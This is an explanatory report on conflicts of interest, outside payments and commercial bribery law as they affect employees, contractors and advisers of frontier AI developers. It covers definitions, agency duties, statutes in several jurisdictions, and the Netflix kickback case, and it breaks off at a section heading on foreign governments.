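# Outside payments and conflicts of interest among staff, contractors and advisers of AI developers

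## Insiders, outside parties and what a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest arises when a private interest could improperly sway a judgement that someone owes to another. People who work for or advise a frontier AI developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI that builds the most capable general-purpose models) can have one when somebody other than the developer pays them, gives them things, invests in their ventures or offers them a job. The payer might be a supplier hoping for an order, a rival, an investor, a campaign group or a foreign government. Most of the concepts come from medicine, the civil service and the law of agency, which have long dealt with such payments. There is much less evidence about AI developers. BSI, the British standards body, describes a fear that bad actors will bribe AI specialists to poison training data or alter a model's outputs, but it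 cites no case, and the same page promotes an anti-bribery standard that BSI sells.

In this report, an insider is anyone who has access to a developer's decisions, secrets or models, or a say in them. An outside party is anyone other than the developer who pays, or could pay, an insider.

### Who the insiders are

Employees and executives usually have the most access. Depending on the job, they can read unreleased research, product plans and source code, and some can access a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model without the developer. Executives choose suppliers, sign partnerships and decide when a model is ready for release. An ordinary engineer has less formal power but still makes many small decisions, such as which test results to report to managers.

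Staff can also act together. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount that after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had assured them of a job for every one of them. An outside party had therefore offered insiders a benefit during a dispute over who should run the company. The offer was public, and the letter doesn't show whether it influenced anyone's decision to sign.

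Contractors include freelancers hired directly by the developer and people employed by a vendor. They include data labellers, who write or rate the example answers a model learns from, and support staff, who handle users' accounts and complaints. Each sees only some of the developer's information, perhaps the rating instructions, the outputs of an unreleased model or a customer's records. Contractors have almost no formal authority, but ratings are used in training, so a labeller's many small judgements can shift how a model behaves. The vendor may also serve rival developers at the same time.

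Advisers are the most mixed group. They include directors, members of safety councils, academic consultants, and evaluators (outside people or bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices). They tend to see less of the daily work than employees do, but what they see bears on large decisions, and many have a main job elsewhere. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in venture-backed start-ups typically take board seats to reduce their own risk. Some directors therefore owe their seats to an outside party from the start. Evaluators often need the developer's cooperation to do their work, which raises a separate problem about their independence.

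Companies do not always classify people this way. ISO's *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), a guidance standard for all types of organisation, groups directors, employees and temporary staff as "personnel". It groups contractors, consultants, advisers, vendors and investors as "business associates", whom an organisation can influence to varying degrees. A conflict-of-interest policy that covers only personnel excludes most contractors and many advisers.

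### What an outside party might want

The examples here are invented, except where they mention a real accusation.

- A purchase or partnership: a cloud company pays a "consulting fee" to the manager who compares bids for computing capacity. If the fee is secret, it is a kickback.
- Secrets: a rival offers a researcher money to describe an unpublished training method. (An OpenAI engineer stands accused of recording meetings, a case that belongs with foreign governments.)
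- A change in a model's behaviour: a retailer pays a labeller to give high ratings to answers that recommend its products.
- A softer or harsher safety judgement: an investor who wants an early release hints at future work for an evaluator, or a competitor pays the same evaluator to find more fault.
- A public or political voice: a campaign group pays a well-known safety researcher to speak for a bill, and the researcher appears before legislators as an independent expert.

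### The definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest. Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003) quotes this passage with Thompson's examples, which are a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary interest and financial gain as the secondary interest.

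The primary interest is what the professional role exists to serve. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain or protect, and there is normally nothing wrong with having it. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on Thompson's work in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, and stressed that the conflict exists whether or not anyone is unduly influenced. Saying that an engineer has a conflict of interest therefore describes her situation without judging her character.

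The primary interest of an insider at an AI developer has to be identified case by case. A procurement manager owes the company good chips at a fair price. An evaluator owes an accurate finding to everyone who will rely on it. A director's primary interest can be harder to identify. Fan and Nguyen describe OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit and a for-profit arm operate together, and the friction on its board that followed. People who disagree about what a board is for will also disagree about which interests are secondary.

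People who are told they have a conflict of interest often answer that they are honest. Archon Fung and Thompson count this among the common mistakes about the subject, as Harsha reports in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*. The Institute of Medicine's committee gave practical reasons for not investigating motives. Outsiders can rarely establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The committee was also unconvinced by the reply "judge my decision, not my finances", because many of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. These problems also apply to an evaluator's verdict that a model is safe to release.

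Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee measured by how likely undue influence is and how bad the result would be. It judged likelihood by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It judged harm by the value of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences and the strength of accountability. By these criteria, a labeller whose ratings a second person checks would have a mild conflict, while a lone evaluator whose report goes straight into a release decision would have a severe one, even if the fee were modest. The committee cited research suggesting that small gifts can influence people without their noticing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has a policy that separates one-off conflicts, such as buying holiday gifts from a company that a staff member's spouse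 owns, from continuing ones, such as a staff member's seat on the board of a paid supplier.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Policies commonly sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and apparent ones. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, which governments adopted for public officials in 2003, give the clearest version. Under the same categories, an evaluator has an actual conflict if she owns shares in the developer whose model she is testing. She has a potential conflict if she owns shares in a developer whose models she does not test, because an actual conflict would arise if she were assigned to test them. She has only an apparent conflict if she sold the shares last year but an old filing still lists them.

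ISO uses the same scheme, and so do most medical bodies. *Policies on doctors' declaration of interests in medical organisations* reports that 29 of 31 policies refer to all three kinds. The Institute of Medicine's committee objected that talk of "actual" and "perceived" conflicts suggests there is no real conflict until somebody favours the secondary interest, and that a loose category of appearances invites accusations from people who know little about the case. The first objection does not apply to the OECD's definition, under which an actual conflict needs only an interest that could influence a present duty. The second is stronger. An apparent conflict in the OECD's sense calls for a correction of the record and perhaps an explanation, and treating it as a lesser offence would be unfair to the evaluator who sold her shares.

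### Bias, disloyalty, corruption and disagreement

Suppose a manager at an AI developer compares bids to build a data centre, and one comes from her brother's firm. She has a conflict of interest as soon as that bid arrives, even if she scores it fairly. If she scores it higher than it deserves, perhaps without noticing, that is bias. If she passes her brother the other bidders' prices, she is disloyal to her employer. If she takes money in return for the contract, it is corruption, and the exchange is a quid pro quo (a benefit in return for a particular act or decision). The OECD guidelines reserve "conflict of interest" for the stage before the harm. Once a private interest has compromised an official's duties, they recommend calling it misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

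If the brother were not involved, and the manager thought the more expensive bid more reliable while her colleagues thought she was wasting money, that would be honest disagreement. Much of the argument inside AI developers about how fast to release models is also honest disagreement. One account that Fan and Nguyen cite attributed OpenAI's board struggle to a disagreement between people who favoured commercialisation and people who favoured the nonprofit mission. If that account is right, the two camps were weighing different primary interests. The Institute of Medicine's committee called such cases conflicts of obligation, and disclosure or recusal (taking no part in the decision) does little to resolve them.

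### Two hard cases

An engineer at an AI developer owns shares in a company that supplies its chips. The shares are a secondary interest, but she does not buy chips for her employer or make any other judgement that affects the shares, so her conflict of interest is only potential. It becomes actual if she writes the benchmark the purchasing team relies on, or advises on which chips the next model should run on, because she then influences the purchase, whatever her job title and even if someone else approves it. If she learns of a large order and buys more shares before the news is public, the separate problem is misuse of her employer's confidential information.

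Making the engineer sell her shares would be excessive. Fung and Thompson warn against rules of that sort, giving the example of an education economist who could not work on the US government's student loan policy because she was still paying off her own student loan, as many Americans are. Recording the engineer's shares and reviewing them when her duties change should be enough.

A researcher's strong unpaid loyalty to a cause is harder to classify, and the literature is divided on it. An example is a researcher who writes safety assessments and believes that AI development should slow down. ISO lists political and religious interests among those that can create a conflict. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that beliefs and intellectual commitments are not conflicts of interest, and offers three rules of thumb for telling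 them apart. First, a person can in theory get rid of a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but cannot shed training or a conviction. Second, a conflict of interest creates bias in a consistent direction, as industry sponsorship favours the sponsor. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, because a sponsor can fund a whole field.

They also worry about who gets excluded. They cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees, which found that every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision favourable to industry, and that no expert had to step aside for supporting a product. *Understanding “interests”* (2025), however, cites growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems for physicians and researchers, though it acknowledges that financial interests have been studied more.

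Bero and Grundy's second rule does not quite work for this researcher, because anybody who knows him could predict which way his convictions pull, even though the convictions of scientists as a whole pull in every direction. Their first rule is more useful, because he can resign from the board of a campaign group but not from a belief. The belief alone is best treated as a known viewpoint, which a developer can balance by having someone with a different view read the same evidence. An office in the group, a duty to it, or the hope of a job there is a separate loyalty that he could give up, and that is a conflict of interest even if he is never paid. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* reports the legal scholar Marc Rodwin's framing, which allows for such cases because it refers to incentives or conflicting loyalties, though he also counts allegiance to a viewpoint as a loyalty.

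### Principal, agent and informed consent

Lawyers analyze the same situations as relationships between a principal and an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law, agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. According to DeMott and Tan (2025), agents always owe their principals a fiduciary duty in both English and American law. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act only in another's interest and not to profit from the position without consent.

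The Restatement divides this general duty into narrower ones. An agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with work for the principal or through use of the position, must not help the principal's competitors while the agency lasts, and must not use confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An agent can break the rule on benefits even if the principal loses no money and the agent's judgement doesn't change, as when a procurement manager takes a supplier's fee but still picks the best supplier.

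The remedy for an undisclosed commission can be severe. Maitland Chambers' *FHR European Ventures LLP & Ors v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014) summarises an English case in which a firm advising investors on buying a hotel had agreed a €10 million commission with the sellers for finding a buyer, and failed to tell the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that an agent who takes such a commission holds it on trust for the principal, so the principal can claim the money itself.

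There is no breach if the principal gives informed consent. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that both could expect in the ordinary course. If an employee consults for a bidder, telling the employer "I do some consulting" would not be enough. Partial disclosure is not enough in English courts either, as Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions* (2025) explains.

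Employees are agents, and directors owe fiduciary duties because of their office. A vendor's labeller may be a subagent, someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, but only if the vendor is the developer's agent and not just a supplier. Whether advisers owe fiduciary duties depends on what they have undertaken to do. In *Hopcraft*, a 2025 case about commissions that lenders paid to car dealers, the UK Supreme Court set a high standard for finding a fiduciary relationship, according to Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025). CMS's *Secret commissions* reports that the court found the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty. A consultant who gives a developer an occasional opinion might not owe one either.

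Only the principal can give consent, and it protects only the principal. This limit matters most for safety work. A developer may know about an evaluator's shares in the company and accept them, but the governments and users who rely on the evaluator's report have not consented, and the developer's consent does not reduce the threat that the shares pose to the primary interest.

### From payment to act

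A payment creates an interest, the interest bears on a judgement, and the judgement leads to an act. For example, a chip start-up might pay an AI developer's head of hardware a monthly fee for advice.

| Link | In the example | Tools that work here |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The start-up offers the fee and he accepts | Bribery offences deter both sides; bans on gifts, outside work and outside holdings rule the arrangement out beforehand; foreign-agent laws can expose it if a foreign government stands behind the payer |
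| Interest | He wants the fee to continue and the start-up to do well | Disclosure makes the interest known; informed consent can make it lawful; divestment (selling or giving up the interest) ends it |
| Judgement | He compares the start-up's chips with others | Recusal gives the comparison to someone else |
| Act | He recommends an order, or praises the chips in public | Bans on paid advocacy stop him from arguing for his payer; detection uncovers the payment or the act, and punishment can follow |

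None of the tools in the table makes a person's judgement impartial. If people can be swayed without knowing it, telling the head of hardware to be impartial will not help much, so the tools either keep the interest away from the decision or deal with the decision's results. Disclosure alone does even less. The OECD guidelines state that registering an interest does not resolve a conflict, and somebody still has to act on the information. Recusal works best for a narrow interest, since a chief executive with many outside holdings, such as Sam Altman, might often have to step out of decisions.

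The links do not always come in this order. A gratuity is a reward given after an act, without prior agreement, so the payment comes last. If insiders learn to expect such rewards, the expectation can influence them beforehand. Selling secrets does not involve the judgement link. A support worker who copies customer records for money has no decision to step aside from and is unlikely to declare the buyer on a form, so the remaining safeguards are criminal law, limits on the worker's access, and detection.

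## Bribery of private employees and agents

Many countries make it a crime to bribe an employee or agent of a private organisation in relation to its affairs, an offence lawyers call commercial bribery. The clearest case is a cloud company secretly paying a developer's purchasing manager, but the offence can also cover payments that look more respectable, such as a start-up giving "advisory" shares to an engineer at a potential customer. Whether it does depends on the wording of each statute, which varies considerably.

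### The elements of the offence

Under New York's statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 180.00*, a person commits the basic offence by conferring any benefit on an employee, agent or fiduciary, or by offering or agreeing to do so, without the consent of the employer or principal. The payer must intend to influence the recipient's conduct in relation to the employer's or principal's affairs.

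The benefit need not be cash. Hong Kong's unusually full definition, reprinted in HKAPA's *Prevention of Bribery Ordinance (Cap. 201)*, covers gifts, loans, commissions, valuable securities, jobs, contracts and release from debts, but not entertainment. British law refers to a "financial or other advantage" and leaves the meaning to common sense. Shares, options and consulting contracts would count in both places. A vendor's dinner is a harder case in Britain than in Hong Kong. The CPS's *Bribery Act 2010*, guidance from the heads of the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office, accepts reasonable and proportionate hospitality as an established part of business. More lavish hospitality makes it easier to infer that the host wanted something improper, especially if somebody concealed it.

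The recipient must be acting for someone else. *Private Sector Corruption*, an explanation of Hong Kong law by the territory's anti-corruption commission (ICAC), counts as agents directors, consultants and staff at any level who have authority or responsibility to act for the principal. That would include most of a developer's insiders. A labeller employed by a vendor is also an agent, but primarily the vendor's, which makes it harder to determine whose consent matters.

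The ICAC explains that consent to the payment must come from the recipient's principal, generally the owner or the board, and that approval by the payer's own company does not count. If a start-up grants shares to a developer's engineer, for example, a vote by the start-up's directors does not protect her.

In New York, the payer needs only to intend to influence the recipient's conduct. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 180.05* requires more of the recipient, who must solicit or accept the benefit "upon an agreement or understanding" that it will influence her conduct. If a vendor gives an engineer shares in the hope of an order, and she honestly believes they are pay for her comments on the product, the vendor can be guilty while she is not. The payment does not have to succeed, so the vendor can be guilty of offering the shares even if she refuses them.

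### Gifts, gratuities, kickbacks and undisclosed interests

A gift differs from a bribe mainly in the giver's intent, which prosecutors have to infer. The CPS guidance allows them to do so from the circumstances, including the value of the advantage. It gives an example from the Law Commission, which proposed the British reform: an interview held over an open briefcase full of money could amount to an implied offer.

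New York's wording does not easily cover gratuities. A payment cannot influence a decision already made, so a prosecutor would have to show that the payer meant to influence the next one. British law expressly covers rewards, but only those for improper conduct. If a supplier sent an engineer a watch after she had fairly chosen it for a contract, the gift would not be a reward for improper conduct, though it could still cause trouble if she is about to choose again.

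A kickback is a bribe in which a supplier pays the person who steers business to it, often as a percentage of that business, which makes the purpose of the payment easier to see. An undisclosed interest can exist without a bribe. An engineer who buys a supplier's shares on the stock market and recommends the supplier without disclosing them may have breached her duty to her employer, but nobody has bribed her, because nobody gave her anything. Advisory shares are harder to classify because the supplier gives them to the engineer, and the dispute is about what they were for.

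### New York and California

In New York, the basic offence is a misdemeanour for both the payer and the recipient. According to the New York State Senate's *Commercial bribing in the first degree*, paying becomes a felony when the benefit exceeds $1,000 and causes the employer or principal more than $250 of economic harm. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 180.08* has the matching felony for the recipient. The harm requirement suits purchasing fraud better than safety work. If a rival paid an evaluator to make a test report more or less critical, the developer might suffer no measurable financial loss, and the crime would then remain a misdemeanour even if the report was important.

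California's version matters more for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. In the text that FindLaw gives as current in January 2026, an employee commits commercial bribery if she "corruptly" takes money or anything else of value from an outsider, without her employer's knowledge or consent, in return for using or agreeing to use her position to benefit the payer. The payer is also guilty. The statute defines "employee" to include officers, directors and agents, and it exempts anything worth $250 or less. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 641.3* gives the maximum jail term for a bribe of up to $1,000 as one year in county jail.

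A Californian prosecutor would have difficulty proving that the engineer acted "corruptly", which Grace Legal Group, a law firm, paraphrases as intending to injure or defraud her employer or one of its competitors. In New York it is enough that the vendor meant to influence her. In California she could argue that she thought the product was the best available and meant no harm. Her silence about the shares would count against her, because hiding a payment from someone entitled to know about it is good evidence of an intent to defraud.

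### The UK Bribery Act

The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* is based instead on improper performance. Sections 3 to 5 apply to anything a person does in the course of business or employment, if others expect her to do it in good faith or impartially, or if doing it puts her in a position of trust. She performs it improperly when she breaches that expectation, judged by what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect. The Act doesn't make the employer's lack of consent a separate element, although consent affects what anyone would expect of her.

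Section 1 deals with payers and section 2 with recipients. In the familiar case, the payer offers, promises or gives an advantage to induce or reward improper performance. An offence can also occur when accepting the advantage is itself improper, and the prosecution then does not have to prove that the recipient promised anything in return. Under section 2, an evaluator who is expected to be impartial and takes money from the developer's rival during a test could be guilty on accepting it, even if she did not realise that she was acting improperly. The payer, however, must know or believe that her acceptance is improper.

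This is much broader than New York's "agreement or understanding". An individual can go to prison for up to ten years. In England and Wales, though, a prosecution needs the personal consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or the Director of the Serious Fraud Office. Under the guidance, prosecutors must also weigh the public interest, so a single incident with minor harm may never reach court.

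The Act applies if any part of the offence takes place in the UK. It also applies to conduct entirely abroad if the person is, for example, a British citizen or ordinarily resident in the UK. A British researcher in a developer's San Francisco office is therefore subject to it. If her work there is not subject to UK law, a court deciding what people could expect of her must disregard local custom, such as a common practice of taking advisory shares, unless the written law of the place permits or requires it.

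Under section 7, a commercial organisation is guilty if someone who performs services for it bribes another person to win business or a business advantage for it, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The person may be an employee, an agent or a subsidiary, and the company need only do part of its business in the UK. A chip start-up whose salesman bribes a developer's manager could face this charge. The developer could not be charged under section 7 for the manager's conduct because, according to the CPS guidance, the section does not apply to taking bribes. Developers thus have a stronger legal reason to stop their people from paying bribes than from accepting them, although accepting bribes is the greater danger to the developer's own decisions.

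### Hong Kong and the European Union

Section 9 of Hong Kong's ordinance is closer to New York's law because liability depends on the principal's permission. The ICAC gives the examples of an employee who takes a supplier's money for awarding it a contract, and an outsider who pays an employee to disclose the company's client database. The second example would describe the sale of an AI developer's secrets if the employee disclosed a training method instead. Criminals made a similar payment when they bribed support contractors at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for customer data. Section 9 also covers an agent who uses a false document to deceive the principal, which could help where investigators can prove that an invoice was false but not why a payment was made.

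The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/1021 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 29 April 2026, replaces a 2003 framework decision on corruption in the private sector. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the directive's date of entry into force is 1 June 2026, and member states have until 1 June 2028 to put most of it into national law. eucrim's *Directive on combatting corruption adopted and published* notes that Denmark is not bound by it. Until a member state changes its law, the existing national offence continues to apply there, for example to an engineer in France or Germany.

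The directive treats private bribery as an undue advantage in return for a breach of duty, whether the recipient is a director or an ordinary worker. Travers Smith's *Raising the bar* explains that a breach of duty includes, at a minimum, breaking the law, professional rules or the company's internal instructions. A developer's handbook could therefore help define the crime. If the handbook requires staff to declare any stake in a bidder before they compare bids, a vendor who pays an engineer to skip the declaration and favour its bid is paying for a breach of duty.

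A new EU anti-corruption directive may change how Belgium treats private bribery. According to A&O Shearman's *New EU Directive On Combatting Corruption* (2026), a Belgian recipient currently escapes liability if the company knew of the arrangement or consented to it, even implicitly. The directive requires prosecutors to prove that the recipient breached a duty, but not that the company was unaware. The firm is not certain that Belgium will amend its law to match. If it does, prosecutors will no longer have to show what a developer's managers knew about an adviser's side income. The directive also allows courts to infer intention from objective circumstances, which helps because there is usually no confession.

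### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute against commercial bribery, so federal prosecutors use other laws. The Travel Act makes it a crime to cross state lines, or to use the mail or other interstate facilities, to carry on certain unlawful activities, including bribery that violates state law. In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this includes bribing private employees. The defendants had arranged to pay an employee of a geological exploration company for its confidential data, which is much like paying a researcher for a developer's results. Because the charge depends on a state offence, that state's limits also apply, including California's requirement of a corrupt intent.

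The second route is honest-services fraud, a form of mail or wire fraud in which someone schemes to deprive an employer or the public of a person's honest services. Prosecutors once used it against many kinds of disloyalty, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a case against a former chief executive of Enron. Judge Tashima wrote in a Ninth Circuit opinion soon afterwards that, under *Skilling*, the offence is unconstitutionally vague when applied to conduct other than bribery and kickbacks. An executive who secretly steers a contract to a company she already owns is self-dealing, which alone no longer counts as honest-services fraud.

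Section 666 of the federal criminal code covers bribes to agents of organisations, including private ones, that receive more than $10,000 in a year under a federal assistance programme, if the bribe concerns business worth at least $5,000. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the section does not make it a crime for state and local officials to accept gratuities. The case concerned a mayor who took money from a truck dealer after the city had bought trucks from it. The same statutory wording applies to private agents, so the section probably does not cover a thank-you payment to a developer's employee either. The section could well apply to a developer with a large federal research grant, but probably not to one that only sells its models to a federal agency at a commercial price, because courts have tended to distinguish assistance from ordinary purchases.

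### The Netflix case

Michael Kail's case comes closest to the problem at AI developers. As Netflix's vice-president of IT operations from 2011 to 2014, he could approve contracts with small technology vendors, and nine of them gave him money, stock options or both. *Former Netflix Executive Convicted Of Receiving Bribes And Kickbacks From Companies Contracting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2021) and *Former Netflix executive sentenced to 30 months for bribes and kickbacks* (IRS, 2021) describe the evidence vendor by vendor.

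| Vendor | What Kail received or was promised | What Netflix bought |
|---|---|---|
| Netenrich | 12% of its billings to Netflix, about $269,986 | Staffing and IT services |
| VistaraIT | 15% of its billings, about $177,863 | An IT product |
| Platfora | Options on up to 75,000 shares, about 0.25% of the company | A data analytics contract at $250,000 a year |
| Sumo Logic | Share options | Over $300,000 of services, then an $800,000 contract |
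| Netskope | $5,000 a month and share options | A $112,500 contract |
| Maginatics | The right to buy up to 30,000 shares, which made him about $120,000 | Storage, a small amount and then ten times as much |
| ElasticBox | A promise of shares or options | Cloud contracts for $600,000 and $850,000 |
| Numerify | An early option on 36,000 shares | An $85,000 software subscription |
| Docurated | Two rounds of options | A $120,000 contract |

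According to both accounts, he received Netskope options, but the first gives the number as 71,500 and the second as 106,000.

The payments from Netenrich and VistaraIT were typical kickbacks. They went to a company that Kail controlled, which had no employees or business premises, and they stopped after he left Netflix. The arrangement with Platfora looked more like an ordinary start-up advisory deal. In July 2013, after drinks with its chief executive, Kail wrote that he looked forward to helping "in both a Netflix and Advisory capacity". He signed the advisory agreement two days later. Shortly afterwards he gave Platfora a competitor's bid price, and in September he signed Netflix's contract with the company, although his staff preferred a rival product that Netflix was already paying for.

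Netflix's code of ethics and its "Culture Deck", a statement of how the company works, required employees to disclose actual and apparent conflicts of interest and to report gifts from would-be vendors. When Netflix's chief executive inquired, Kail falsely denied that he was formally working with Platfora, and he resigned from the advisory position the following week. Many of the employees who tested the vendors' software thought they were using free trials and didn't know that Netflix was paying for it.

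A jury convicted Kail in 2021 on 28 of 29 counts of wire fraud, mail fraud and money laundering. The judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison, fined him $50,000 and ordered him to forfeit $700,000. Prosecutors did not charge any of the vendors. *Ex-Netflix VP Michael Kail is going to prison*, in The Business of Business, reports that Kail maintained he was innocent, had done Netflix no harm and had done nothing that was unusual in Silicon Valley.

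Kail's appeal concerned the limit set in *Skilling*. He argued that the jury instructions allowed a conviction for lawful advisory work. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Michael Kail* (2025), a non-precedential decision, because the trial judge had told jurors that undisclosed conflicts, secret payments or self-dealing alone were not enough to convict. The court agreed with Kail, in effect, that an executive who merely advises a vendor in secret has not committed honest-services fraud; the prosecution had to prove a quid pro quo.

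Every vendor who testified denied that there had been an exchange, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions because documents from the time showed one. In one email to Sumo Logic, which is difficult to read as neutral technical advice, Kail complained that it was becoming harder to "champion Sumo internally" when the product kept performing badly.

The court also upheld a finding that Netflix had lost $1,505,000. Of this, $1,385,000 was for VistaraIT, whose product Netflix never rolled out, and $120,000 was for Docurated, whose product did not work with Netflix's Mac software. The judges attributed no loss to the other seven vendors. Some of their products may have been worth the price, but that did not clear Kail, because a supplier can bribe a company's employee and still sell the company a decent product.

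### Recovering the money

An employer can also sue, without having to prove everything a prosecutor must. English law defines a civil bribe, or secret commission, without reference to corrupt motives. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), it is a payment to an agent by someone who knows that the agent is acting for the other side of the deal, made without the other side's knowledge and consent. The payer is liable for the amount of the bribe. Under *FHR v Cedar*, the hotel-commission case, the recipient holds the bribe on trust for the principal, so an employer can claim shares that have risen in value rather than just their original worth. A developer can start a civil claim itself, whereas the forfeiture order in Kail's case came out of a prosecution that took years.

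*Hopcraft* also limits these claims. The car buyers who sued the lenders lost on bribery because the dealers were not fiduciaries. The court reasoned that a dealer who offers to find a customer a loan is still trying to sell a car, and that no reasonable onlooker would think otherwise. It also held that a contractual duty to give disinterested advice does not by itself make a payment a civil bribe, overruling an earlier Court of Appeal decision. One customer won, but under a consumer credit statute that would not help an AI company.

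This should make little difference for a developer's employee with authority over purchases, because the developer relies on her loyalty when it lets her choose. It could make a large difference for outside advisers. If a developer hires a consultant to compare data-centre suppliers under a contract that requires only impartial advice, it may be able to sue the consultant for breach of contract but not to recover a supplier's secret payment as a bribe. The developer would be better protected if the consultant had expressly agreed to act only in its interest. Vaguely disclosing "relationships with vendors" is also a poor defence for an adviser who does owe that loyalty, because partial disclosure does not secure informed consent.

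### Advisory shares: a worked example

In an invented case, a start-up that sells software for assigning computing jobs to chips in a data centre gives the infrastructure lead at an AI developer advisory shares worth about $40,000. Four months later she recommends the start-up's product, and the developer signs a contract for $600,000 a year. A rival product of the same quality would have cost $50,000 less. The table applies the statutes to four versions of this case. The last column assumes that part of the conduct took place in the UK. Several answers are judgements about the statutes' wording, and a court might disagree with them.

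| What happened | New York | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| She told her employer everything beforehand, the employer agreed, and a colleague chose the product | No offence, because the employer consented | No offence, because the employer knew and consented | Probably no offence, because she breached no expectation |
| She hid the shares, and emails link them to the purchase | Both sides guilty, probably of the felony | Both sides probably guilty, if the concealment shows an intent to defraud | Both sides guilty |
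| She hid the shares, gave real product advice, and nothing links them to the purchase | The start-up guilty only if it meant to influence her; she is probably not guilty | Probably no offence, because she gave nothing in return | She may be guilty, if accepting the shares was itself improper |
| The shares came after the recommendation, as thanks, and nobody had promised them | Hard to prosecute unless the start-up had future orders in mind | Doubtful without proof of an exchange | Guilty if they rewarded an improper recommendation; otherwise doubtful |

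In the second version, the benefit already exceeds $1,000, so the $50,000 difference in price raises the New York offence from a misdemeanour to a felony. If the start-up's product had been cheaper, the felony charge would probably fail, but the misdemeanour would remain. Price is not an element of the crime in California, but a good price would help her argue that she intended no harm. UK prosecutors would care less about the price than about whether her employer expected an impartial comparison, which it surely did. They could also charge the start-up under section 7 if someone acting for it gave her the shares to win the contract.

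In the third version, the outcome depends on ordinary records. If she attended monthly product meetings and wrote detailed comments, the shares look like pay for advice. If the agreement was for "strategic support" and she did nothing until her employer needed new software, a jury could infer that the start-up was paying for her recommendation. The timing and the usual rate for such advice also matter. An email to a colleague dismissing the product she recommended would be more damaging to her than any of this evidence. Federal prosecutors would need the same sort of evidence, because after *Skilling* her silence alone would not prove honest-services fraud.

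She can remove most of the doubt by giving her employer a full account before she accepts, including the number of shares, the duties attached to them and any purchase she expects the developer to consider. New York's statute requires the employer's consent, whereas California's refers to "knowledge or consent". If a manager knew about the shares but never answered her email, that might be enough to defeat a charge in California but not in New York. Consent to the shares isn't necessarily consent to her choosing the product. If she recommends the start-up after her employer has asked her to leave that decision to others, a British court could still find that she acted improperly.

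### How strong a tool is criminal law?

Unlike a company's internal rules, criminal law reaches the payer, who has never signed the developer's code of conduct and cannot be disciplined under it. It also gives state investigators a reason to look at bank accounts that an employer has no right to see. Under Netflix's disclosure rules, Kail gave a false answer and resigned from one advisory post, while the FBI and the tax authorities found that nine vendors had paid him and that a house had been bought with the proceeds. Prison is also a more serious threat than dismissal to an executive who could find another job within weeks.

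The usual reply is that a prosecutor needs a bargain she can prove, and the Kail case supports this. The vendors' witnesses denied any deal, so the verdict rested on what Kail and the vendors had written down. People leave much less evidence when they exchange favours without discussing them, as some may do because each understands what the other hopes for. Kail took the first payments in 2012, a jury convicted him in 2021 and the appeal ended in 2025. A developer that must choose a supplier or decide whether to release a model this month cannot wait for a verdict. The threat of punishment also deters people less if detection is unlikely.

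The reply is right about honest-services fraud and about recipients in New York. It is less convincing for the British offence of improperly accepting an advantage, or for a civil claim over a secret commission, since neither requires proof that anyone promised anything. But even small gifts from a vendor can shift an engineer's judgement, and no bribery law does much about that if the vendor stayed within the rules and the engineer was open about the gifts. Criminal law is probably the strongest tool against someone who sells contracts or secrets for money, but it is a poor one for the ordinary advisory relationship, where the parties may sincerely believe that they are only exchanging advice for shares.

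It also works better when the employer has already told staff what they may accept. In New York and Hong Kong the employer decides what it consents to, in the EU its instructions help to define a breach of duty, and in Britain they affect what a reasonable person would expect. If a developer has never told its staff whether they may take shares from a supplier, an employee can more easily say, as Kail did, that everybody does it.

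## Payments and favours from foreign governments

A foreign government may pay an insider for the same reasons a company would, since many governments buy AI systems and invest in the firms that build them. It may also want things that few vendors would pay for, such as the private details of its critics. The United States and Britain have offences that deal specifically with foreign states. These depend on different facts from commercial bribery, which depends largely on whether the employer consented.

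### How a state differs from other payers

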